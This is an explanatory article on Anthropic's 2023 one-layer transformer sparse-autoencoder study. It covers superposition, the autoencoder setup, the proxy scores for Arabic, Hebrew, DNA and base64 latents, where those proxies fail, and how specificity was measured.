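# The Arabic, DNA, Hebrew and base64 latents in Anthropic's 2023 one-layer transformer study

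## The one-layer model, its dictionaries and the four latents

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set it has learned. Researchers train sparse autoencoders hoping to find parts of a language model that people can understand. Anthropic, an AI company, published an early and unusually detailed demonstration in October 2023, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which trained sparse autoencoders on a tiny language model and examined four of the resulting units at length. One is active on Arabic script, one on DNA sequences, one on Hebrew script and one on base64, a way of writing computer data in ordinary characters.

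The paper calls these units "features". In the field, "feature" can also mean a property of the text that the language model represents, and showing that a learned unit matches such a property requires evidence. Many researchers therefore call the units "latents" and keep "feature" for the property. An autoencoder's dictionary is the full set of directions it has learned.

### Why neurons make poor units

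The obvious parts of a neural network to study are its neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the result through a simple function and outputs a single number, its activation. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, a summary for general readers, compares studying these networks to neuroscience, though experiments on artificial networks are far easier because researchers can record every neuron at once and silence or stimulate any of them.

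Interpreting the recorded numbers is harder, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. In Anthropic's small model, one neuron is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text, so someone who knows only that it is active knows rather little about the text. In Inception v1, an older image classifier, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one kind of input is monosemantic.

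One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied it in networks small enough to understand completely. The activations of *n* neurons are a point in a space of *n* dimensions. Only *n* directions in that space can be perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore give every feature its own nearly perpendicular direction. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, features interfere with one another, so when one is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two sparse features are rarely active together and a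 nonlinear function can remove the faint false signals.

In their simplest experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how often each feature was absent. With dense features, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 along its neighbour's direction. The experiment shows that superposition can arise in ordinary training, but not that language models rely on it, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

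They also acknowledged that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Defining it as any function of the input is too broad, and defining it as any property a human would understand is too narrow, since a network might discover something that people have not. They preferred to define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

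A network that uses superposition has polysemantic neurons, because it has more features than neurons and cannot give each feature its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this pigeonhole argument, and *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) draws the same inference. However, polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. Bricken and colleagues discovered this when they first tried to build language models without superposition. They trained some models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic.

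A toy case explains why. Take a model with a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D, never present together, each of which settles what the next token will be. (A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and predicts, often a word or part of one.)

- If the neuron is on for A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three options. Its average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
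- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two options. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even though the model has no superposition. So a neuron that responds to both citations and Korean is, by itself, weak evidence for superposition. The result also led Bricken and colleagues to give up on designing a cleaner model and instead decompose an ordinary one after training.

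### The transformer

The model they chose is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and is about as small as one can be while still posing the problem. It has one attention block and one MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron, the part of a transformer that holds its neurons). Researchers at Anthropic had already analysed one-layer models with attention but no MLP. With the MLP added, the authors considered the model "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand".

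The model turns each token into a list of 128 numbers, the residual stream, to which the attention block and the MLP layer add their outputs. The attention block adds information from earlier tokens. The MLP layer then multiplies the stream by a matrix to get 512 numbers, one for each neuron, and applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix converts these 512 activations back to 128 numbers, which the model adds to the stream. Finally, after a rescaling step (layer normalisation), an "unembedding" matrix converts the stream into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the model assigns that token a higher probability of coming next.

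The ReLU acts on each of the 512 MLP activations separately, which creates some pressure for features to line up with individual neurons. The residual stream has no such pressure. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an individual MLP neuron has a clear meaning, though often it doesn't.

Anthropic trained the model on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text, which it preferred to its internal data so that others could reproduce the work. The researchers guessed that training such a small model on so much text would give cleaner representations. They also expected a one-layer model to have fewer features to find and valued it for being easier to interpret at the output end. Almost everything after the MLP neurons is linear, so a change in their activity has a nearly proportional effect on the logits. The researchers acknowledged that a model with such a linear structure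 is more likely than a deep one to represent features as directions, so success here might not carry over to models with many layers. Sparse autoencoders had by then found interpretable directions in some multilayer models too, which slightly reduced this concern.

### The autoencoder

The autoencoder takes the 512 neuron activations on one token and tries to express them as a baseline plus a few directions, each multiplied by some strength. It consists of an encoder, which decides how active each latent is, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activations from the latents:

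$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\,\mathbf{f}+\mathbf{b}_d$$

Here **x** is the list of 512 neuron activations, and **b**_d is a learned baseline of the same length, which the encoder subtracts from **x**. With *m* latents, the encoder matrix *W_e* has *m* rows and 512 columns. Each row contains the weights that one latent uses to sum the neurons' activations after the subtraction. The encoder bias **b**_e adds a constant to each sum, and a negative constant helps keep a latent off most of the time. The ReLU sets any negative total to zero, which gives **f**, the list of latent activations. Column *i* of the decoder matrix *W_d* is the direction of latent *i*, a pattern over the 512 neurons. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation and adds the results to **b**_d to get **x̂**, the reconstruction.

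Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in X}\Big(\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert\mathbf{f}\rVert_1\Big)$$

*X* is the set of training examples and |*X*| their number. The first term inside the brackets is the squared error of the reconstruction, though the actual training averaged it over the 512 entries. The second is the L1 penalty, where ‖**f**‖₁ is the sum of all the latent activations and the constant *λ* sets its weight. The penalty makes the code sparse because turning a latent on lowers the total loss only if each unit of activation reduces the error by more than *λ*. As a result, nearly all the latents stay at zero on any given token.

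Without a constraint, the autoencoder could halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues therefore held every column of *W_d* at length one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) developed the method in parallel and applied it to larger models. Their paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, uses much the same constraint, but makes the encoder the transpose of the decoder, so that a single vector both detects a latent and represents it. Anthropic let the encoder and decoder differ, and found that latents with similar decoder directions have encoder vectors that point further apart, which helps to keep the latents from triggering one another. Each latent in this study therefore has two vectors, and its "direction" is always the decoder's.

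Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose a weak method, the sparse autoencoder, which computes a sparse code for a given **x** with one matrix and a ReLU. Finding the best such code is a hard computational problem, and stronger algorithms exist, but the team worried that these might recover information from the activations that the transformer itself cannot read. A sparse autoencoder has roughly the architecture of an MLP layer, so the model could plausibly extract whatever the autoencoder can.

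To get training data for the autoencoder, they ran the transformer on 40 million passages from the Pile and kept the neuron activations at 250 tokens in each, which gave 10 billion examples. Training ran for a million steps of 8,192 examples each, using just over 8 billion examples without repeating any. Four times early in training, they looked for latents that had stopped firing and reset them to fit examples that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

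The autoencoder is trained only on the language model's neuron activations, and its loss doesn't include the model's predictions. If a latent has a sensible effect on the next-token prediction, that is new evidence about the latent, because the autoencoder wasn't trained to produce that effect.

### Names of runs and latents

Anthropic trained two transformers, A and B, on the same data with the same settings but different random seeds, which set the numbers each network starts from. The study focuses on A and uses B for comparison. Anthropic then trained dictionaries of several sizes on each transformer. A/0 has 512 latents, as many as the transformer has neurons, A/1 has 4,096 and A/2 has 16,384, with sizes reaching 131,072 in A/5. Larger dictionaries tend to replace one latent with several narrower ones, an effect known as feature splitting.

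In the name A/1/3450, A is the transformer, 1 is the dictionary and 3450 is the latent's number in that dictionary. The numbers are only labels, so latent 3450 in B/1 has no special connection with A/1/3450. Names such as A/neurons/489 refer to the transformer's own neurons.

All four case studies come from A/1, which reconstructs the MLP layer's activations imperfectly. When its reconstruction replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the layer provides. Not all of A/1's 4,096 latents are useful. In a sample of 100 million examples, 168 never fired and another 292 fired less than once in a million.

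### The four latents

| Latent | Context | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A/1/3450 | Arabic script | سلام |
| A/1/2937 | DNA sequences | CCTGGTACTGTACG |
| A/1/2357 | base64 strings | dQw4w9WgXcQ |
| A/1/416 | Hebrew script | שלום |

A context is the kind of text that a latent supposedly detects. The Arabic and Hebrew examples are the words for "peace". A/1/3450 corresponds to the Arabic script rather than the Arabic language, so it is also active on Persian and Urdu. The DNA and base64 examples come from *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (Bricken, 2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the study.

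Base64 is a way of writing binary data with 64 printable characters: the uppercase and lowercase English letters, the ten digits, + and /. An encoder splits every three bytes into four groups of six bits and writes one character for each group, so "foobar" becomes "Zm9vYmFy" (Josefsson, *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings*, 2006). The example in the table is the end of a YouTube link. Links use a variant with - and _ in place of + and /, but this string contains none of those four characters.

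For each context, the authors chose the latent that is most active in it. Other latents usually respond to the same context. A/1 has several latents for Arabic script and three for base64, but only one for DNA.

### How the text reaches the model

A latent has one activation per token, and token boundaries do not always fall where a reader would expect. The model's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses byte-pair encoding. This method builds a vocabulary by starting from single bytes and merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a body of text into a new token, then repeating this thousands of times. Common English words become single tokens, while a DNA sequence is split into short pieces such as `AGT` and `GCC`.

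The merging creates patterns in the tokens even when the text is random. For example, the vocabulary has a token for `89`, so the tokenizer splits `Bq89mp` in a base64 string into `Bq`, `89` and `mp`, never into `Bq`, `8`, `9` and `mp`. If a digit is a token by itself, the next token will not be another digit, because the tokenizer would have joined the two.

In Arabic and Hebrew, by contrast, a single letter may take two tokens. Computers store text as bytes, and in UTF-8, the usual scheme, an unaccented English letter takes one byte while an Arabic or Hebrew letter takes two. The Arabic letter ث is character U+062B in Unicode, the international catalogue of characters, and its number in binary is 11000101011. UTF-8 puts the first five digits into one byte, after the marker 110, and the last six into another, after the marker 10. This gives the bytes 11011000 and 10101011, written `\xd8`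 and `\xab` in hexadecimal. Byte-pair encoding merges bytes that occur together often enough in the text used to build the vocabulary. It did not merge these two, so the model receives ث as the token `\xd8` followed by the token `\xab`.

The first half of a character is a better guide to its script than the second. `\xd8` and `\xd9` often begin an Arabic letter, and `\xd7` begins most characters in the main Hebrew block of Unicode. But `\xab` can complete a character in many scripts, so identifying the script requires the token before it. A latent labelled "Arabic script" might be active on first halves, second halves or both, and the label doesn't specify which.

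### Five claims

A low training loss would not show that any latent means what its label suggests. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether an autoencoder had found good latents and, in their words, had "yet to find anything satisfactory". For general guidance they fell back on several rough signs, including how often latents fire and whether they seem interpretable on inspection. For the four latents they set out to establish five specific claims:

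1. **Specificity.** When the latent is active, the context is usually present.
2. **Sensitivity.** When the context is present, the latent is usually active.
3. **Downstream effect.** The latent changes the model's predictions in a way that suits the context.
4. **Not a neuron.** The latent does not correspond to any single neuron.
5. **Universality.** Dictionary learning on a different model finds a similar latent.

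A latent can satisfy one of these and fail another. If it fired only on a single Arabic letter, it would have perfect specificity but very low sensitivity. It could also track Arabic script accurately without affecting the output, in which case the autoencoder would have picked up a regularity in the text that the transformer doesn't use. The comparison with neurons rules out the possibility that the layer already contained a clean Arabic neuron and the dictionary merely reproduced it. A counterpart in transformer B would make it less likely that the latent is an accident of one training run.

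The authors were most careful about specificity, because a polysemantic unit can usually be recognized by its firing on something clearly unrelated. Checking for that over millions of tokens requires a rule that a computer can apply. This is a large part of why they picked these four latents. Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64 can largely be identified by their characters alone, while nobody has an equally simple rule for text about fantasy games.

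## Scoring text for Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64

Bricken and colleagues wrote a scoring rule for each of the four contexts. They call these rules proxies because each one stands in for a person who would read the text and decide whether it belongs to that context. A proxy uses only the text and some simple counts from the training data, not the latent or anything else inside the transformer.

### A likelihood ratio

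For a string of text *s*, the score is

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{context})}{P(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of *s* in text from the context, and the denominator is its probability in the training data as a whole. A score of zero means the string is equally likely in both, so it is no evidence for or against the context. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each extra nat multiplies the ratio by about 2.72. A string with a score of 2.3 nats is about ten times as likely in the context as in the training data as a whole.

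By Bayes' rule, the ratio also equals *P*(context | *s*) / *P*(context), the factor by which knowing *s* multiplies the probability of the context. A positive score therefore means that *s* makes the context more probable, though it may still be improbable. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, so a score of 2.3 nats raises its probability to just 1.3%. Bricken and colleagues still use zero as the threshold when they need a yes or no for Arabic or DNA.

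They chose a logarithm because latents act linearly on the logits, which they thought would push a latent's activation to track log-likelihoods. They offer this only as an intuition, but a short calculation supports it. Take a token *t* that appears only in Arabic text, and suppose that *s* helps to predict *t* only by showing whether the text is Arabic. Then

$$P(t\mid s)=P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)\,P(t\mid\text{Arabic})$$

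Taking logarithms and applying Bayes' rule to the first factor gives

$$\log P(t\mid s)=\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)}+\log P(\text{Arabic})+\log P(t\mid\text{Arabic})$$

The last two terms are the same for every *s*, so the ideal log-probability of *t* rises by one nat for each nat of the score. Logits are log-probabilities, apart from a constant shared by all tokens, and a latent adds a roughly fixed amount to each logit per unit of its activation. A latent whose activation was proportional to the score could therefore correct the logits by the right amount, however strong the evidence. Real latents will match this less closely, because many tokens appear in several contexts and the model's final rescaling step is not linear.

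The score applies to a string, while a latent has an activation on each token. That activation can also depend on earlier tokens. Bricken and colleagues therefore consider the strings that end at the current token and keep the highest score:

$$\text{score}(t_n)=\max_{k\le n}\;\log\frac{P(t_k\ldots t_n\mid\text{context})}{P(t_k\ldots t_n)}$$

An English sentence before a DNA sequence does no harm, since the best string can start after it.

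### DNA and base64: counting characters

For the denominator, the authors multiply the frequencies of the string's tokens in the training data:

$$P(s)=\prod_{t\in s}p(t)$$

The score treats each token as an independent draw. For the numerator, "Towards Monosemanticity" models DNA as random characters from A, C, G and T, each with probability 1/4, and base64 as random characters from its 64-character set, each with probability 1/64. Any other character gets probability 10⁻¹⁰, which lowers the logarithm of the numerator by about 23 nats. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so a string's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

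Take `CAT` as a single token and suppose that it makes up one in 100,000 tokens. (This frequency and the other token frequencies in the examples below are invented.) The DNA model gives it a probability of (1/4)³, or 1/64, so its score is

$$\ln\frac{1/64}{10^{-5}}\approx 7.4$$

By this measure `CAT` is about 1,560 times as likely in DNA as in ordinary text, even when it comes from an article about CAT scans. The numerator concerns text already known to be DNA, where three letters drawn from four are easy to match by chance. In general, a token made entirely of permitted characters scores above zero if it is rarer than the frequency shown here:

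| Characters in the token | DNA | base64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 64 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 1 in 4,096 |
| 3 | 1 in 64 | 1 in 262,144 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 1 in 16,777,216 |

In the DNA column, almost any token spelled with only A, C, G and T passes, including a plain `A`, so Bricken and colleagues require at least two tokens when they score DNA. In "(CAT scan)", for example, the token before `CAT` is an opening bracket. If one token in 1,000 is an opening bracket, the bracket scores −16.1 and the pair scores −8.8. However, the first token of a real DNA sequence may also fail, because the only pair ending there includes the token before the sequence.

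The base64 column is much stricter. A five-letter English word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens scores about −9, because a random base64 string would hardly ever spell it. Short, rare fragments, such as pieces of surnames or variable names, can still pass.

Scores for both contexts grow with length. If `AGT` and similar tokens each make up one in a million tokens, each adds 9.7 nats, and ten in a row score 97. A true log-likelihood ratio could not get that high. Since *P*(DNA | *s*) is at most 1, the likelihood ratio is at most 1/*P*(DNA), so if DNA made up 0.1% of the data, the log of the ratio could be at most 6.9 nats. The estimate exceeds this limit because DNA tokens usually come in long runs, and multiplying their individual frequencies greatly underestimates the probability of ten in a row. The size of a DNA score is therefore a poor guide to the strength of the evidence. Bricken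 and colleagues found that the scores fell into two well-separated groups and used only the sign.

If the strings can be of any length, this growth can also make the proxy label an English word as DNA because of the sequence before it. Suppose the word "The", with a space before it, follows those ten DNA tokens and has a frequency of one in 1,000. Its three forbidden characters (the space, *h* and *e*) bring its own score to about −64, but the full string still scores 33.

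### Arabic and Hebrew: using Unicode blocks

Arabic and Hebrew are not random strings of letters, so giving every letter the same probability would be a bad model of either. The authors avoid having to model the languages by using Bayes' rule:

$$P(s\mid\text{Arabic})=\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)\,P(s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

*P*(Arabic | *s*) is easy to estimate because Unicode assigns Arabic characters to several numbered ranges, called blocks, including U+0600 to U+06FF and U+0750 to U+077F. The researchers set the probability to 1 if every character in *s* comes from these blocks, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. They estimate *P*(Arabic) by applying the same test to a random sample of the data.

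Some tokens are only part of a character, such as the `\xd8` and `\xab` that together form ث. When a string is just one such token, the authors sample its occurrences and use the fraction that are part of an Arabic character.

Dividing the formula by *P*(*s*) gives the score, and *P*(*s*) cancels:

$$\log\frac{P(s\mid\text{Arabic})}{P(s)}=\log\frac{P(\text{Arabic}\mid s)}{P(\text{Arabic})}$$

Token frequencies and string length therefore have no effect on the score. With Arabic at 0.13% of tokens, a string written entirely in Arabic characters scores ln(1/0.0013), or about 6.6 nats. A string containing a non-Arabic character scores about −16.4. Only fragments of characters can score between these values, so the score is close to a yes-or-no test, even though it uses the same formula as the DNA score.

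The Arabic score cannot rise along a passage, which fits poorly with the reason *Towards Monosemanticity* gives for taking the maximum over strings. Its example is that the Arabic latent might fire more strongly towards the end of a long Arabic passage. Here the maximum mainly helps with characters split across tokens. The string `\xd8` `\xab` is a complete Arabic letter and gets the full score of 6.6, however low `\xab` scores alone.

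Taking the maximum can also cause a mistake. Suppose 1% of occurrences of `\xab` belong to Arabic letters. The token alone then scores ln(0.01/0.0013), about 2 nats, which is above zero. The Russian letter Ы is `\xd0` followed by `\xab` in UTF-8. If the tokenizer splits it, the two-token string scores −16.4, but the maximum is the 2 nats from `\xab` alone, so the Russian letter is labeled as Arabic. Any fragment that belongs to Arabic more than 0.13% of the time carries this risk.

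Hebrew is scored the same way, with its own blocks and its own frequency. Rarer scripts have a higher maximum score. If Hebrew made up 0.01% of tokens, its maximum would be 9.2 nats, and a Hebrew score of 9 would be no stronger evidence of Hebrew than a score of 6.6 is of Arabic.

### Text that the proxies get wrong

The most common error for the two scripts involves characters that many scripts share. Arabic has its own comma and question mark, which lie in the Arabic block, but it uses the same space and full stop as English. The proxy counts the space and full stop as foreign even in the middle of an Arabic sentence. In his thesis, Bricken gives the example of a newline where the Arabic latent is active but the proxy's score is low. He also mentions errors from odd tokenization. Some of these may come from tokens that begin with a space. An Arabic token of that kind would score −16.4 because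 of its first character.

This problem is well known outside AI. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Script Property* (2025), part of the Unicode standard, warns that using block names in place of scripts "generally leads to poor results". The standard gives each character a script value, and characters that many scripts use, such as the comma, have the value Common. Programs that choose fonts for mixed text divide it into runs, which are stretches they treat as one script. A proxy built on runs could count the space between two Arabic words as Arabic. The simpler proxy at least recovers quickly, since a new string can begin at the next Arabic letter.

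The DNA proxy's score may not recover at all. Biologists often write DNA in groups of three letters, as in `TGG AGT`, and Bricken and colleagues report that the space makes the proxy fail. Suppose the tokens are `TGG` and `AGT` with a space attached in front, each with a frequency of one in a million. The first scores 9.7 and the second −13.4, for a total of −3.7. Every further group with a space lowers the total by 13.4, so a whole page of DNA written like this would score below zero from the second group on. The proxy also misses sequences with punctuation or missing bases, which biologists commonly write as N.

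In the string `5'-TCT`, the prefix `5'-` marks the end of the strand where the sequence starts. The DNA latent is active on the prefix's last two characters, `'-`, but the proxy gives them a low score because neither is a base. The proxy measures whether the text so far is DNA, whereas a language model predicts what comes next, and DNA should follow this prefix.

For base64, the main error runs the other way: the proxy accepts too much. Hexadecimal is another way of writing binary data, with two characters for each byte, drawn from the digits and the letters A to F. Josefsson gives an example of six bytes that are `14FB9C03D97E` in hexadecimal and `FPucA9l+` in base64. All 16 hexadecimal characters are also base64 characters, so the proxy has no forbidden character to penalise. If the token `9C` has a frequency of one in 100,000, its base64 score is

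$$\ln\frac{(1/64)^2}{10^{-5}}\approx 3.2$$

A 32-character hexadecimal string, the length of a common kind of file fingerprint, would score about 51 nats if it consisted of 16 such tokens. A better estimate of *P*(*s*) would make the score negative. If hexadecimal makes up 0.1% of text, the probability of this string in the data is at least 0.001 × (1/16)³², while its probability in base64 is (1/64)³². The ratio is then at most 1,000 × (1/4)³², or about −37 nats. The proxy has the wrong sign because its denominator ignores the tendency of hexadecimal tokens to follow one another. Bricken and colleagues similarly say that hexadecimal strings activate the proxy because they are so unlike the data overall.

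The transformer distinguishes hexadecimal from base64. A/1 has a separate latent for hexadecimal, A/1/3817, and even the smallest dictionary has one, A/0/119. Anthropic researchers had also found a hexadecimal neuron in earlier one-layer models with a different activation function. Separate latents make sense for prediction because hexadecimal uses only 16 characters, and a model predicting base64 would put probability on 48 others that can't continue the string. The proxy counts hexadecimal as base64, so it records a miss when the base64 latent doesn't activate on hexadecimal, even though the latent is behaving as its label implies. The researchers think the proxy's breadth is the main reason its correlation with the latent is only 0.38.

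Bricken and colleagues could have compared the contexts with each other as well as with general text. A hexadecimal model that gives each character probability 1/16 scores hexadecimal strings 1.4 nats per character higher than the base64 model does, or 44 nats higher over 32 characters. The team built proxies for hexadecimal and binary and found them helpful, but did not use them in the paper.

The base64 proxy also rejects some real base64. Under Josefsson's standard, an encoder may add one or two `=` signs at the end to complete the last group of four characters. Email systems break long base64 text into lines of at most 76 characters, and the variant for web addresses uses `-` and `_`. The proxy's alphabet doesn't include any of these characters or the line breaks. The accumulated score can offset the penalty for one of them only if the string before it is long enough.

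### Why use a separate rule, and when none exists

A person who names a latent has usually just read its strongest examples, and if the same person then judges further examples, they can stretch the label to fit them. A proxy, despite its many errors, gives the same answer whether or not the latent is active. It also covers tokens on which the latent is inactive, which is necessary for finding missed cases. Arabic makes up 0.13% of tokens, so a reader would have to check about 770 random tokens on average to find a single Arabic one.

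The proxy becomes a less independent check once researchers start explaining disagreements. It is clearly wrong about `TGG AGT`. Hexadecimal is also a convincing explanation, because it differs from base64 and another latent covers it. But if researchers blamed the proxy for every mismatch without checking the text, no result could count against their label. Writing down the proxy's weaknesses before running the comparison would make such explanations more credible.

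Most contexts have no proxy this simple. One could build a similar proxy for French by estimating *P*(*s* | French) from French text, but someone would first have to identify that text as French. Sarcasm is harder because a word list would miss some sarcastic text and include unrelated text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a much larger Anthropic model, and wrote in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that the likelihood method "does not generalize to more abstract features".

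Instead of using a formula, *Scaling Monosemanticity* had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a latent's description fitted the text on which the latent was active. The scale ran from 0, for an irrelevant description, to 3, for one that cleanly identified the text. This method can test a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, but it relies on a model's judgement, which is harder to inspect than a formula. Because it rates only text on which the latent is active, it also cannot reveal text that fits the description but fails to activate the latent.

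Human labels can cover concepts that no character rule could define, but they take effort to produce. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses data in which people have marked where each concept is present. It calculates precision *P* and recall *R*, called specificity and sensitivity here, and matches each concept to the latent with the highest F1 score. That score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), is high only when both *P* and *R* are high. The best of many latents may score well by chance, which researchers can check by testing the match again on fresh data.

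*SynthSAEBench* (2026) removes the uncertainty about the labels by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Researchers can then compute the same three measures for each latent against its best-matching true feature. This is a good way to compare methods for training autoencoders, but it cannot show whether the label "Arabic script" is correct for a latent from a real language model.

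## Is the context present when the latent fires?

To test specificity, Bricken and colleagues recorded each latent's activation over a large sample of text. They grouped the tokens that activated each latent by activation strength, then used the proxy to find what share of each group belonged to the context.

Statisticians call this share precision. They would usually take "specificity" to mean how often the latent is inactive on tokens outside the context. That measure would be almost useless here, because a latent that fired at random on one token in a thousand would be inactive on 99.9% of non-Arabic tokens, even though hardly any of its activations would be on Arabic.

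The authors put specificity ahead of sensitivity because a latent that misses some Arabic text may still have only one meaning, but if it also fires on English dialogue, it has at least two. They argued that showing a latent fires only in one rare context would rule out "the typical form of polysemanticity". *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* sets a stricter standard. It requires a unit to correspond to a single variable that affects the model's computation, and splitting the unit further must not improve the explanation. A latent that fires only on Arabic text could still fail this standard if it did two separate jobs within that text.

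### Results for the four latents

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which A/1/3450 is active, about 620 times the base rate. The share rises with the strength of the activation, from 25% when the latent is barely active to 98% when the activation is above 5. Even 25% is about 190 times the base rate, so a weak activation is evidence of Arabic, although three quarters of the weakest activations are on other text.

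The main evidence that DNA is present when the DNA latent fires comes from reading examples. All ten random examples with activations above 6.0 were DNA. But ten is a small sample, and if only 75% of such tokens were DNA, all ten would still be DNA about 6% of the time.

At lower activations, many of the tokens on which the latent fires don't count as DNA under the proxy. To check whether the latent or the proxy was wrong, "Towards Monosemanticity" takes random examples at four levels of activation, including zero, and sorts them by whether the proxy counts them as DNA. In all but two of the disagreements, the latent was active on real DNA that contained characters the proxy doesn't allow. The people judging these cases had also chosen the label, but this matters less than it would for a vaguer label because DNA is easy to recognise.

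The Hebrew latent is also highly specific when strongly active. It fires weakly on other text, especially in other non-Latin scripts. The proxy classifies some of the strong activations as non-Hebrew too, but many of these seem to be on spaces and punctuation.

Bricken and colleagues judged the base64 latent "quite specific" from its histogram and from random examples at each activation level. The examples are better evidence, because the histogram relies on a proxy for base64, and a latent that often fired on hexadecimal would still look specific by that proxy.

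Any label that is too broad has the same advantage. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that an earlier method had labelled as responding to third-person singular verbs. The latent actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Since "hates" is a third-person singular verb, every activation fits the label and the latent would pass a specificity test. Texts written to match the label revealed the mistake by failing to activate the latent.

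### Why specificity falls at weak activations

In his thesis, Bricken lists three possible explanations:

- The proxy may be wrong, for instance about spaces and punctuation.
- The transformer may be uncertain. If activation reflects confidence, weak activations should sometimes be mistaken, even in a well-calibrated model, meaning one whose 25% guesses are right 25% of the time. It may seem silly for a model not to recognise Arabic, but this one is very weak and receives many characters in two pieces.
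- The autoencoder may be too small. If the transformer uses more features than the dictionary has latents, the missing features may show up as weak activations across many latents.

Reading the rejected tokens reveals the proxy's mistakes, as the DNA comparison shows. For Arabic, researchers could also count a space between two Arabic words as Arabic and see how far the 25% rises. It probably wouldn't reach 98%, because the closest match in transformer B, B/1/1334, is more specific than A/1/3450 at activations between 0 and 1, even though the same proxy was used for both. Unless the two latents treat spaces and punctuation differently, the proxy alone can't explain that difference.

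It is harder to tell whether the false activations come from the transformer's uncertainty or from an inadequate autoencoder. If activation reflects the transformer's confidence that the text is Arabic, the log-odds of Arabic should rise steadily with activation. The odds do rise, from 1:3 at the weakest activations to 49:1 above 5, a gain of about 5 nats. But the log-odds would also rise steadily if the false activations were noise that became exponentially rarer at higher strengths.

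Ablation (setting a latent to zero and measuring how the model's predictions change) could distinguish between these explanations. Suppose the Arabic latent is weakly active in a Russian passage. If the transformer was assigning some probability to Arabic, removing the latent's contribution should improve its prediction of the next Russian character. If the activation was part of a Russian feature that the dictionary lacks, removing it should make that prediction worse.

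Researchers could also train a larger dictionary and see whether the stray activations shrink. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when an autoencoder has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, minimising the reconstruction error leads it to merge parts of correlated features into one latent. The effect is worse in narrower autoencoders, which is a reason to expect the stray activations to shrink in a larger dictionary. Merging also suggests that stray activations should fall on text that has something in common with the context, rather than on random text. The Hebrew latent's weak activations on other scripts fit this prediction, but they would also fit with the transformer itself being uncertain, because different scripts share some of the same bytes.

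The one-layer model's weakness probably doesn't fully explain the decline. Claude 3 Sonnet is far more capable, yet Templeton and colleagues found the same decline in all four of the latents they tested for specificity. They suggested other possible causes. A latent may respond weakly to related ideas, as their Golden Gate Bridge latent seems to do for other San Francisco landmarks. Features whose directions are not quite perpendicular may interfere with one another. The label may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activations.

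### How much weak activations matter

Bricken and colleagues were not very worried about weak activations, because strong ones have larger effects on the model's predictions. To take this into account, they used a plot from *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020), which studied a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to curves of a particular orientation. Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand, a fixed number from each range of activation, without seeing the neuron's activations.

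The images that activated the neuron strongly were mostly curves, but strong activations were so rare that they were invisible on a plot of how often each activation occurred. The authors therefore weighted each activation by its size. If *a*ₜ is the activation on example *t*, the context's share of the total is

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{context}}a_t}{\sum_t a_t}$$

On this measure, curves and imperfect curves contributed 55% of the total.

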